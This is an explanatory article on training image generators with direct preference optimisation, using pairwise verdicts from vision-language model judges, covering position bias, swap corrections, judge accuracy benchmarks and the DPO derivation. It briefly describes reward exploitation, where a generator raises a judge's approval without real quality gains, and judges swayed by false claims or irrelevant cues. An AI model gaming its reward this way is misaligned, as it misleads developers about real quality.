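# Training a generator on pairwise preferences from a multimodal model judge

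## From human labellers to model judges

A generative model first learns what pictures and sentences look like from a very large collection of captioned images, videos and text. This stage does not teach it which of its own outputs people would prefer, so developers then train it on comparisons. The model produces several outputs for one request, a labeller picks the better ones, and further training makes outputs like those more likely. The labellers used to be people, but since about 2023 they have often been other models. For images and video, the labelling model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures or video together with text and answers in text. The model being trained is called the generator, and the VLM that compares its outputs is called the judge.

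Suppose the generator is a text-to-image model, and the prompt is for three red apples on a wooden table beside a sign that reads OPEN. The generator produces four pictures, each from a different random start. Picture A matches the prompt. B has three apples, but its sign reads OPNE. C has the correct sign but four apples. D is the glossiest, with deep saturated reds, but it has two apples and no sign. Four pictures make six pairs (K outputs make K(K−1)/2), and for each pair the judge receives the prompt and both pictures and picks the better one. The choice between A and B is easy, while the choice between B and C is close to a matter of opinion. A judge biased towards rich colour would wrongly pick D over B.

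Each verdict produces a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as the winner and the other as the loser. Training usually uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which increases the winner's probability relative to the loser's. DPO measures this change against a frozen copy of the generator, called the reference model.

The pipeline has three steps: sample candidates, collect verdicts, and update the generator. Developers may run it once over a large batch of prompts or repeat it with each updated generator. The judge supplies only verdicts, not corrected images. The training calculation doesn't have to pass through the judge's weights, so the judge can be a closed commercial model that the developer reaches only over the internet.

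### How a generator produces an output

DPO requires the probability that the generator produces a given output, which is easy to compute for one family of generators and hard for the other.

An autoregressive model builds its output one piece at a time. Chatbots do this with fragments of words, and so does a VLM when it describes a photograph. For image generation, *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) sets out the standard design. A tokenizer turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, so that the picture becomes a grid of whole numbers. Reading the grid row by row gives a sequence of tokens, and the generator learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To draw the apples it samples a first token given the prompt, then a second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the last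 corner. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. The probability of a whole picture x for a prompt c is the product of the steps:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

With a 32 × 32 grid that is 1,024 factors, and the model computes every one of them in the course of drawing.

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. In training, developers add noise to real images and the network learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps, so the apples appear first as red blurs and get stems later. A flow model instead learns a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move at each moment to become a clean one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that both descriptions rest on a learned velocity field that carries noise to data.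 Preference methods treat diffusion and flow models largely alike.

All those steps take computation. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's 6-billion-parameter text-to-image model, reports that the standard version needs about 100 network evaluations per image and a distilled version needs 8. At 100 evaluations each, the four apple pictures take 400 evaluations before judging begins.

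Lai and colleagues class autoregressive models as having an exact likelihood and diffusion models as having only a bound or an approximation. The probability of a diffusion image can't be computed by multiplying 1,024 known factors, so DPO for these models instead uses how well the network removes noise from the winner and from the loser. Some recent designs combine the two kinds of model. *Know, then Draw* (2026) first trains an autoregressive model on visual tokens, then freezes it and adds diffusion modules that render the final image.

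### From human comparisons to AI feedback

Training on comparisons began outside image generation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts to compare pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

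Language-model developers adopted the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual form. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, then have people compare pairs of its answers. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the fine-tuned model's answers, with a penalty that keeps that model close to its starting point.

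Comparing responses typically took tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. Their assistant wrote two responses to a harmful request, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a stated principle. The "constitution" was a set of around ten such principles in ordinary English. They then trained a reward model for reinforcement learning on the model's answers and human labels for helpfulness. They called this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

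Crowdworkers preferred the assistant that Bai and colleagues trained this way to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But the labels were not the only difference, because the new assistant had also learned from its own revised answers before reinforcement learning began. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of label more directly on three text tasks. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-feedback model to those from the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, against 76% of the human-feedback model's.

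Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less well than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), but the final models tied. Part of the gap is expected, since the human training labels came from the same distribution as the test labels. Still, agreement with human labels seems to be only a rough guide to how useful a labeller is for training.

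In the same year, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which rearranges the RLHF objective so that the language model serves as the reward model. A classification loss on pairs then replaces both reward-model training and reinforcement learning. Their preference data still came mostly from people, but because DPO trains directly on comparisons, any model that can compare two outputs can supply the data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for text in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each training step, they sampled two responses from the current model, asked a larger language model which was better, and immediately applied the DPO update.

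GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, made it practical to use a model as the judge in tasks involving images. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) gathered 80,000 instructions about images, sampled four models from a pool of twelve to answer each one, and had GPT-4V rate the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They averaged each answer's ratings, used the averages to form as many as six preference pairs per instruction, dropped the ties, and trained an open VLM on the remaining pairs with DPO. Their generator writes text about images, and the judge rated answers on a scale instead of choosing between two, but the resulting training data are still pairwise preferences. Researchers applied model feedback to image generators within months. *AGFSync* (2024) used AI-generated feedback with the diffusion version of DPO, and Wu, Huang and Wei (2024),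 in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, had GPT-4 Vision annotate four images per prompt on a large scale.

### Three uses of a judge

"The reward comes from a VLM" can describe quite different arrangements, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

**Labelling pairs for DPO.** The judge's six verdicts on the apple pictures go directly into the generator's loss as winners and losers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) is a small text example. A language model wrote 8 candidates for each of 32 prompts, a judge compared 382 pairs in two passes, and the 307 pairs with consistent verdicts became preference data. The first training run used 89 of these pairs and took 4.5 minutes of GPU time.

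**Supplying data for a reward model.** Here the verdicts train a second network to score individual pictures. The generator then trains against that network, and the VLM may never see the new pictures. *Constitutional AI* worked this way, and so did the main experiments of Lee and colleagues. The reward model takes little compute to run, but it imitates the judge's preferences over an old set of outputs. As the generator changes, its outputs become less like that set, and Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Wu and colleagues used the same labels to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference training.

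**Scoring outputs during online reinforcement learning.** In online reinforcement learning, the generator produces fresh outputs throughout training and learns from their scores straight away. Lee and colleagues used a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from training with a reward model built on a labeller of the same size. For image generators, *PromptEcho* (2026) takes a reward from a VLM during reinforcement learning, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses pairwise preferences as the reward. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, scores a group of outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

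The distinction matters most for reward exploitation, in which the judge's approval rises without a matching rise in real quality. In online reinforcement learning, the judge scores every new output the generator tries, whereas DPO on a fixed set of pairs uses a finite list of verdicts and never has the generator's new outputs judged. The method of Guo and colleagues falls between the two because it uses the DPO loss but collects new verdicts at every step.

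Large projects combine these stages. The developers of Z-Image used VLMs to build DPO pairs for text rendering and object counting, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, and people then checked the pairs. For realism, aesthetics and finer instruction-following, they switched to GRPO with a reward model. Human raters supplied its instruction-following labels by clicking on the parts of a prompt that a picture had missed. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) also describes DPO followed by GRPO, and mixes human and model-generated preferences in the DPO stage. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports using DPO for most of this training because learning from a fixed dataset is easier to scale, and keeping GRPO for small refinements.

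### What developers gain, and what they give up

The obvious advantage of model judges is that they are cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 could label one pair of summaries for $0.06, including a second query with the order reversed, compared with $0.67 for a human label from Google Cloud's annotation service. These are 2023 prices for text, and they exclude training annotators and setting up the judge, but the roughly tenfold difference leaves room for considerable error in the estimates. Speed is another advantage, since *Z-Image* describes collecting informative human pairs on matters of taste as slow and dependent on expert annotators.

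A model judge can label a generator's new mistakes the same day they appear, which human labellers could hardly do however much they were paid. *SAIL* (2026) points out that developers usually collect preference data for diffusion models before training, so the data describe the generator less and less well as it changes. If the apple generator learns to spell OPEN, for example, it can learn little more from old pairs about OPNE.

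The best early evidence that this helps comes from text. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, DPO on a fixed dataset began to overfit at around step 3,500, while the version with fresh AI labels kept improving. Human raters preferred the fresh-label model's summaries in 63.74% of comparisons and the fixed-data model's in 7.69%; the rest were ties. The fixed dataset had human labels on older responses, mostly from other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of fresh pairs can outweigh any accuracy lost by using AI labels.

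Changing the criterion is also easier with a model judge than with human labellers, who would have to do a new round of annotation. When Guo and colleagues asked their judge to prefer shorter answers, the trained model's average answer fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality remained above the starting model's.

Training can be expensive even when the judge's verdicts are not, because the generator still has to produce the images. *SPROUT* (2026) reports that generating and scoring images takes more than half of each training iteration for a text-to-image model, and that the compute per iteration grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

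Developers who replace human labellers with a model judge lose a direct link to human preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one output with the probability that a model does, which raises the questions of how well the two match and how the bias affects downstream results. *VLFeedback* (2024), a later paper on the GPT-4V ratings behind Silkie, warns that GPT-4V may favour long but inaccurate answers. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) found that a mix of 25% human and 75% synthetic labels could rival a fully human-labelled set, but only with a statistical correction for the synthetic labels. Plain DPO on the same mix did consistently worse.

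*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) observes that most VLM judges still learn either from human preference data or from closed models that depend heavily on it. The human labels now enter when the judge is trained, and the developer of an image generator usually cannot inspect them.

Some of the reported benefit may also come from feedback making up for poor demonstrations. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* examined chatbots that first imitate a teacher model's answers and then train on a critic model's feedback. It traced virtually all of the gain from the feedback step to the common practice of using a weaker model as teacher than as critic. The finding probably applies best to generators that write text about images, since there is no obvious VLM that could draw the right pictures for an image generator to copy.

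In 2022, Bai and colleagues raised the broader worry that AI supervision automates decisions and may obscure them. To address this, they had the model write out its reasoning. In the apple example, all six verdicts could enter training without anyone having looked at the pictures. People checked Z-Image's text and counting pairs to prevent this.

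## How the judge compares two outputs and how often it is right

Each verdict on the apple pictures comes from one request to the VLM, or two for a more reliable verdict. The request contains instructions, the user's prompt and the two pictures, labelled A and B. For an editing task, it also contains the source image, so the judge can check for changes the generator should not have made.

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a full judging prompt for image editing, which follows the one in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges. The prompt tells the VLM to be impartial and to disregard the order of the responses. It sets four criteria: how well each edit follows the instruction, how much of the source image it preserves, its technical and aesthetic quality, and the spelling and legibility of any text. The judge writes its reasoning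 under each criterion and summarizes the comparison. It then gives a score from 1 (B is significantly better) to 6 (A is significantly better), the letter of the winner, and its confidence between 0 and 1. The scale has no midpoint, so an unsure judge must still favor one response with a 3 or a 4.

Of apple pictures B and C, C is better on the text criterion because its sign is correct, and B is better on the instruction criterion because it has the right number of apples. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh a misspelled sign against an extra apple, so the judge applies its own weighting, which ends up in the training data.

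Prompts used in training can be much shorter. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) trained a language model to choose the settings of a frozen image generator. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, returned either the number of the image that followed the request better and looked better, or a tie.

### Comparing a pair or scoring each picture

A developer could instead have the judge score each picture separately, say from 0 to 10, and treat the higher score as the winner. Four apple pictures would then need four requests instead of six. Li and colleagues tried both formats with the same open models and checked the results against human choices. These are their figures for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters:

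| Human preference data | Separate scores | Pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenAI-Bench, image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, image editing | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| EditScore-Bench, image editing | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, video | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Pairwise comparison did better in almost every case, although the GenArena paper says it did so "universally". One exception was UnifiedReward, which other researchers had already fine-tuned as a reward model. It dropped from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench when it compared pairs.

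Part of the gain comes from ruling out ties. On EditScore-Bench, scoring the two images separately ranked 58.3% of pairs correctly and 18.2% wrongly, and left the other 23.5% tied. Breaking those ties with a coin toss would bring accuracy to about 70%. So a little under half of the 25-point improvement comes from forcing a choice, and the rest seems to come from seeing both images together.

Pairwise verdicts also vary less between runs. Li and colleagues ran the judge five times on identical inputs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They counted a change in scores only if it changed the winner. With pairwise comparison, alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench and from 0.73 to 0.86 on GenAI-Bench.

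Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, found something similar in a newer closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. When it rated the same edit twice, its ratings differed by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, making it the least consistent of their five judges at scoring. In pairwise comparison, however, its verdicts were the most consistent of the five when the order of the two edits was swapped.

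Whether to let the judge declare a tie is less clear. With a tie option, the GenArena judge called a tie on nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner, which Li and colleagues call "laziness bias". Its accuracy on those clear pairs was 54.9%, against 83.9% when it had to choose. For a leaderboard that settles the matter. For preference training it doesn't, because a developer can throw tied pairs away. When the judge did name a winner on a clear pair, it was right about 90% of the time, so the tie option gave fewer labels but cleaner ones. (It also named a winner in about a third of the pairs that people had called ties.)

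The computation needed for pairwise judging grows quickly with the number of candidates, so some designs judge a whole group at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *K-Sort Eval*, have a VLM rank several images together, then give its ranking less weight where it disagrees with human rankings of the same images. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) trains a reward model to score all N responses in one pass, and reports higher accuracy and up to N times less computation than scoring them one at a time.

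### Order flips and the swap correction

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a study of text judges, defines a flip as a change in which response the judge prefers, not in the letter it outputs, after the two responses trade places. For example, a judge comparing two pictures has flipped if it answers "A" in both orders, because "A" is whichever picture comes first.

Let p be the probability that the judge picks picture X when X comes first, and q the probability that it picks X when X comes second. If the two calls are independent, the chance of a flip is

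$$f = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

A judge that always answers "the first one" has p = 1 and q = 0, so it flips on 100% of pairs. A judge that tosses a coin each time has p = q = ½. Its two calls are equally likely to give XX, XY, YX or YY, and XY and YX are flips, so it flips on about 50% of pairs. A judge that consistently prefers one output based only on content has p = q = 1 or p = q = 0 and never flips. A flip rate well above 50% is therefore a sign of position bias, but a rate below 50% could come from position bias, randomness, or both.

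The standard correction is to query the judge with the pictures in both orders and accept a winner only if it picks the same picture both times. Li and colleagues count a disagreement as a tie. Lim and Gandelsman do the same, and also record a tie if either call returns one. Developers building DPO datasets usually discard tied pairs, as in the small text experiment described earlier.

How much this helps follows from a fact that *Will the Judge Flip?* points out: on a flipped pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Flipped pairs therefore contribute an accuracy of exactly 50%. If a judge without a tie option has accuracy a, averaged over both orders, and flip rate f, its accuracy on the pairs that survive is

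$$a_{\text{kept}} = \frac{a - f/2}{1 - f}$$

If a judge with 70% accuracy changes its verdict on 30% of pairs when the order of the two pictures is swapped, discarding those pairs raises its accuracy to about 79% on the rest. This filter removes every verdict from a judge that always picks the first picture. However, it keeps half the verdicts from a judge that picks at random, and half of those are wrong.

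It also does not detect mistakes that the judge makes in both orders. A judge that favours saturated colour will choose the glossy picture D over B whichever comes first, and the pair will be used in training as if it were reliable.

Flips are common even in recent judges. Huang and colleagues tested five judges on image edits: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-plus and GPT-4o with a specialised rubric. Qwen3.5-plus flipped most often, with 60.9% of its verdicts reversed when the order was swapped. Repeating an identical request reversed only 10.5%, so most of its flips came from the order and not from random variation. These judges could also answer "tie", so the 50% figure for a coin-tosser doesn't carry over exactly. The two-order rule would leave Qwen3.5-plus with well under half of its pairs.

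One common measure of position bias can miss it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares a judge's accuracy with the images in their original order and in reverse, and treats a larger gap as stronger bias. This works if the dataset mostly lists the better image on one side. But if the better image comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first image is 50% accurate in both orders, so the gap is zero. Counting the pairs where the judge picks a different image after the order is reversed avoids this problem.

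### The October 2026 audit of 300 prompts

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) examined how useful a judge's choices are to the person who receives the image. The audit used 300 prompts describing culturally specific scenes, 30 from each of ten countries, such as a Chilean family lunch with children finishing homemade pastel de choclo. Each prompt came with three or four existing images, and several people had already rated how well each image matched the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge saw the prompt and images but not the ratings, and picked one image. Seo repeated every decision with the images in three different orders.

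The main judge was Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller relative of the GenArena judge. For the Chilean lunch prompt, it picked whichever image came first, so the rating of its choice was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order. Seo then ran the 8-billion-parameter version on the same prompts. "Gain" below is the average human rating of the chosen image minus the average for a random choice from the same images.

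| | 4B judge | 8B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the first image (chance: 27.8%) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Choice changed with the order | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Gain, all prompts | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Prompts where all three orders agreed | 40.3% | 57.0% |
| Gain where the orders agreed | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Gain where they disagreed | −0.030 | 0.068 |

The 4B judge barely beat random choice. The images it chose had an average rating of 0.770, against 0.730 for random choice and 0.929 for always taking the best-rated image. CLIP, a much simpler model that scores how similar an image is to a text, reached 0.799, and image order can't affect its scores. The judge still responded to the images' content. It changed its answer on 60% of prompts when shown three or four images in three orders, while a judge choosing at random would do so on about 92%.

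The agreement filter worked well for this judge. All of the judge's advantage over random choice came from the 121 prompts the filter kept, where the three orders agreed. On the other 179, the judge did slightly worse than random. The gap between the best and worst images was, if anything, larger on the kept prompts (0.454 against 0.404). Taking a majority vote over the three orders, which keeps every prompt, raised the overall gain from 0.039 to 0.065.

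The 8B judge had almost no position bias and beat CLIP, but its choice still changed on 43% of prompts when the order changed. So a judge can be sensitive to order without favouring any particular position. Here the filter mostly discarded good decisions. On the prompts it rejected, the judge's first answer was still clearly better than random, and those prompts accounted for about 30% of the judge's total gain. The filter therefore no longer separates useful verdicts from useless ones, but the decisions it kept were better on average, so a developer with images to spare might still use it.

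Seo also tried requiring agreement between two different judges. The 4B judge agreed on 59 prompts with SmolVLM2, a weaker model that chose one of the first two positions 93% of the time. The 4B judge's gain on those prompts was −0.060, apparently because the two agreed through a shared bias toward early positions. A second judge is useful if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Agreement with CLIP was much more informative, and the 4B judge's gain was 0.099 on prompts where it agreed with CLIP and −0.018 where it didn't.

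Several checks make it unlikely that the 4B result is an artifact of the set-up. The bias remained when Seo replaced the letters with arbitrary codes (51.8% first picks) and when the judge gave only a choice instead of a full ranking (44.8%). It also wasn't limited to images with similar ratings. The choice changed on 62.8% of the prompts whose images had the most similar ratings and on 53.6% of those whose images had the most different ones. The 8B run used compressed weights, but a 4B run with the same compression matched the original on about 95% of calls.

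The audit has limits as evidence about DPO labels. The judge chose among three or four images, not two, and both models are small by current standards. Seo added the 8B comparison and the analysis of rejected prompts after seeing the main results. Still, the audit gives a good reason to check an agreement filter on the pairs it rejects as well as those it keeps, and to repeat the check after changing the judge.

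### Accuracy against human choices

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 human-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, with outputs from 23 models and agents. On text-to-image pairs, Hu and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Judge | Agreement with human choice |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% |
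| Agreement among human annotators | 95.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on each of the four tasks, where guessing would get 50%. Older reward models trained on human preferences did worse than the large VLMs. ImageReward, once a standard choice, reached 54.0%. These results date from January 2026 at the latest, and the best judges at the end of 2026 are probably better.

The figures don't translate directly into an error rate for training labels, because Hu and colleagues filtered out both easy and ambiguous pairs. They first ran nine VLM judges on each pair in both orders and dropped the pairs on which at least 90% of verdicts agreed, which lowers the judges' scores. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair, and Hu and colleagues dropped those where the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which raises the human ceiling. About half the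 pairs survived. Selection can have a large effect. Qwen3-VL-8B got 83.7% on EditScore-Bench in the GenArena tests and 61.7% on the editing pairs here.

Judges agreed with people less often on pairs from the same model than on pairs from different models, by up to 12 percentage points. Two pictures from one generator tend to share a style and a level of polish, so the judge can't use differences in either to choose between them. In DPO, both candidates usually come from the same generator, so a benchmark average may overstate the accuracy of the labels unless the training pairs include many easy ones.

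Judges' accuracy also depends on the kind of prompt. The benchmark's supplement, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), reports 73–74% accuracy for the top judges on prompts from OneIG-Bench, a general image benchmark. On prompts from WISE, which test whether a picture reflects knowledge about the world, judges scored between 47% and 66%.

For generators that write text about images, the usual tests of a judge are VL-RewardBench, with 1,247 pairs, and the first Multimodal RewardBench, with 5,211. When Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) released *Multimodal RewardBench*, the best judges got 72% of its pairs right. On VL-RewardBench, *You Only Judge Once* reports 75.0% for GPT-5 and 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over task categories. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 62.4% for GPT-4o when averaged the same way and 65.8% when every pair counts equally, so a three-point difference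 between two papers may only reflect how they averaged.

### Irrelevant context

A judge can also react to cues unrelated to quality. Huang and colleagues added 13 such cues to 1,196 image edits or to the way they presented them, and used separate models and human checks to test whether the visual cues left the edits intact. Falsely telling the judge that most other evaluators preferred one candidate raised that candidate's win rate with all five judges. Every judge agreed with people less when this claim favoured the edit people had rejected, and more when it favoured the one they had preferred.

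A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture changed ratings more than adjusting the brightness or colour of the whole image. In pairwise comparison, the sticker and overlaid text tended to count against a candidate, while extra saturation, an aesthetic filter and a watermark made little difference. This is mildly reassuring about the glossy apple picture, but modestly changing the saturation of a finished edit is a weaker test than using a picture that a generator made glossy from the start.

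Telling the judge to ignore something doesn't reliably work either. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 VLMs label phrases such as "kicked the bucket" as literal or figurative in a sentence. The task needed only the sentence, and the instructions said to disregard any picture. Adding a picture that matched the meaning changed 20.5% of labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%.

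The changes didn't follow the pictures' content. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the meaning shown. Overall agreement with people stayed at about 54% with either picture or none, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancelled out. The task was labelling rather than comparing two outputs, but the same cancellation can happen in comparisons. Two judging set-ups can have the same benchmark accuracy and still disagree about many of the individual pairs that DPO trains on.

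Image format can matter just as much. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs whether an agent had completed a task in a simple grid world. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs when the frames were combined into one image and 78% when they were separate images. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent between the two formats, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including about 94% of the successful runs. A developer who puts two candidates side by side in one image to save money should probably test that layout first.

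### Judges trained without human labels

To train a judge, a developer needs pairs of answers with a known winner, and can make them without human labels by deliberately adding errors to good answers. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* starts from Llama-3.2-11B, an open VLM, and has it describe images. The same model then rewrites some descriptions with errors, for example by changing a skyline of modern skyscrapers into a suburb of colonial houses. The original counts as the winner. For questions with short answers, the model answers each question many times. If at least five attempts agree on the most common answer, that answer is the winner and a randomly chosen different answer is the loser.

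The model next judges these pairs and writes out its reasoning. The method keeps only the reasoning that leads to the expected winner in both orders, fine-tunes the model on it, and repeats the process with the improved judge. The swap correction is therefore part of the judge's training, before the judge labels anything for a generator.

Over four rounds, the judge's average accuracy on VL-RewardBench went from 38.3% to 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and finally 53.8%. This is a large gain, but the original model did worse than a coin toss and the trained one does only a little better. On general instructions the final judge reached 50.3%, just above GPT-4o's 49.1%, and its detection of invented details improved from 30.4% to 51.4%. On the first Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose less, from 49.9% to 53.9%, and accuracy on safety hardly moved (31.7% to 32.9%). Swapping details in captions teaches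 the model to check descriptions against images, which probably does little to help it judge whether an answer is harmful.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains only a single linear layer on the internal activations of a frozen VLM, using an altered caption as the loser in each training pair. The resulting judge beat GPT-4o's published score on VL-RewardBench by 6.6 points, which puts the judge at about 72%. However, its safety scores on the first Multimodal RewardBench reflected the length of the answers rather than their content.

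## How a preference pair changes the generator

When the judge prefers picture A to picture B, DPO uses a single loss function to turn that preference into a change in the generator's weights. The loss follows from two assumptions, one about how labellers choose and one about how far the generator may move from its starting point.

### From a verdict to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues take the first assumption from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every output y a hidden reward r(x, y) for the prompt x. The chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

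$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two pictures with equal rewards each win half the time, and a picture whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every picture's reward for a prompt changes nothing. The model has no room for a judge that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or for one that picks whichever picture comes first.

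The second assumption is the usual RLHF objective. The generator π should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the generator's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and without the penalty the generator may produce the same few high-reward answers every time.

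This objective has an exact solution. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, a paper on video generators, write out the steps. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). The generator can't affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best generator is π*: the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

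The smaller β is, the more a difference in reward changes the generator. If picture A's reward is 0.2 higher than picture D's, the best generator multiplies the odds of A over D by e² ≈ 7.4 when β = 0.1, but by only about 1.5 when β = 0.5.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every picture the generator could draw. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

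The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the trainable generator π_θ in place of π*, and asking it to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

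Standard RLHF keeps four models in memory, while DPO keeps two, the generator and a frozen copy of it, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### One pair, worked through

Call ρ(y) an output's log-ratio. The margin m is β times the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and the loss is −log σ(m). Here are four states of the same pair with β = 0.1:

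| State of the generator | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Winner up, loser down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Winner down, loser up | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Both down | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

At the start of training, the generator and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. A log-ratio of +2 for the winner means that the generator is about 7.4 times as likely to produce it as the reference model is, and a log-ratio of −3 for the loser means that the generator is about a twentieth as likely to produce it. The difference between the two log-ratios is 5, which is multiplied by β to give the margin of 0.5.

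The gradient weight in the last column is σ(−m). It comes from differentiating the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The update shrinks as the generator's ranking of the two comes to match the judge's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this scaling could make a language model degenerate.

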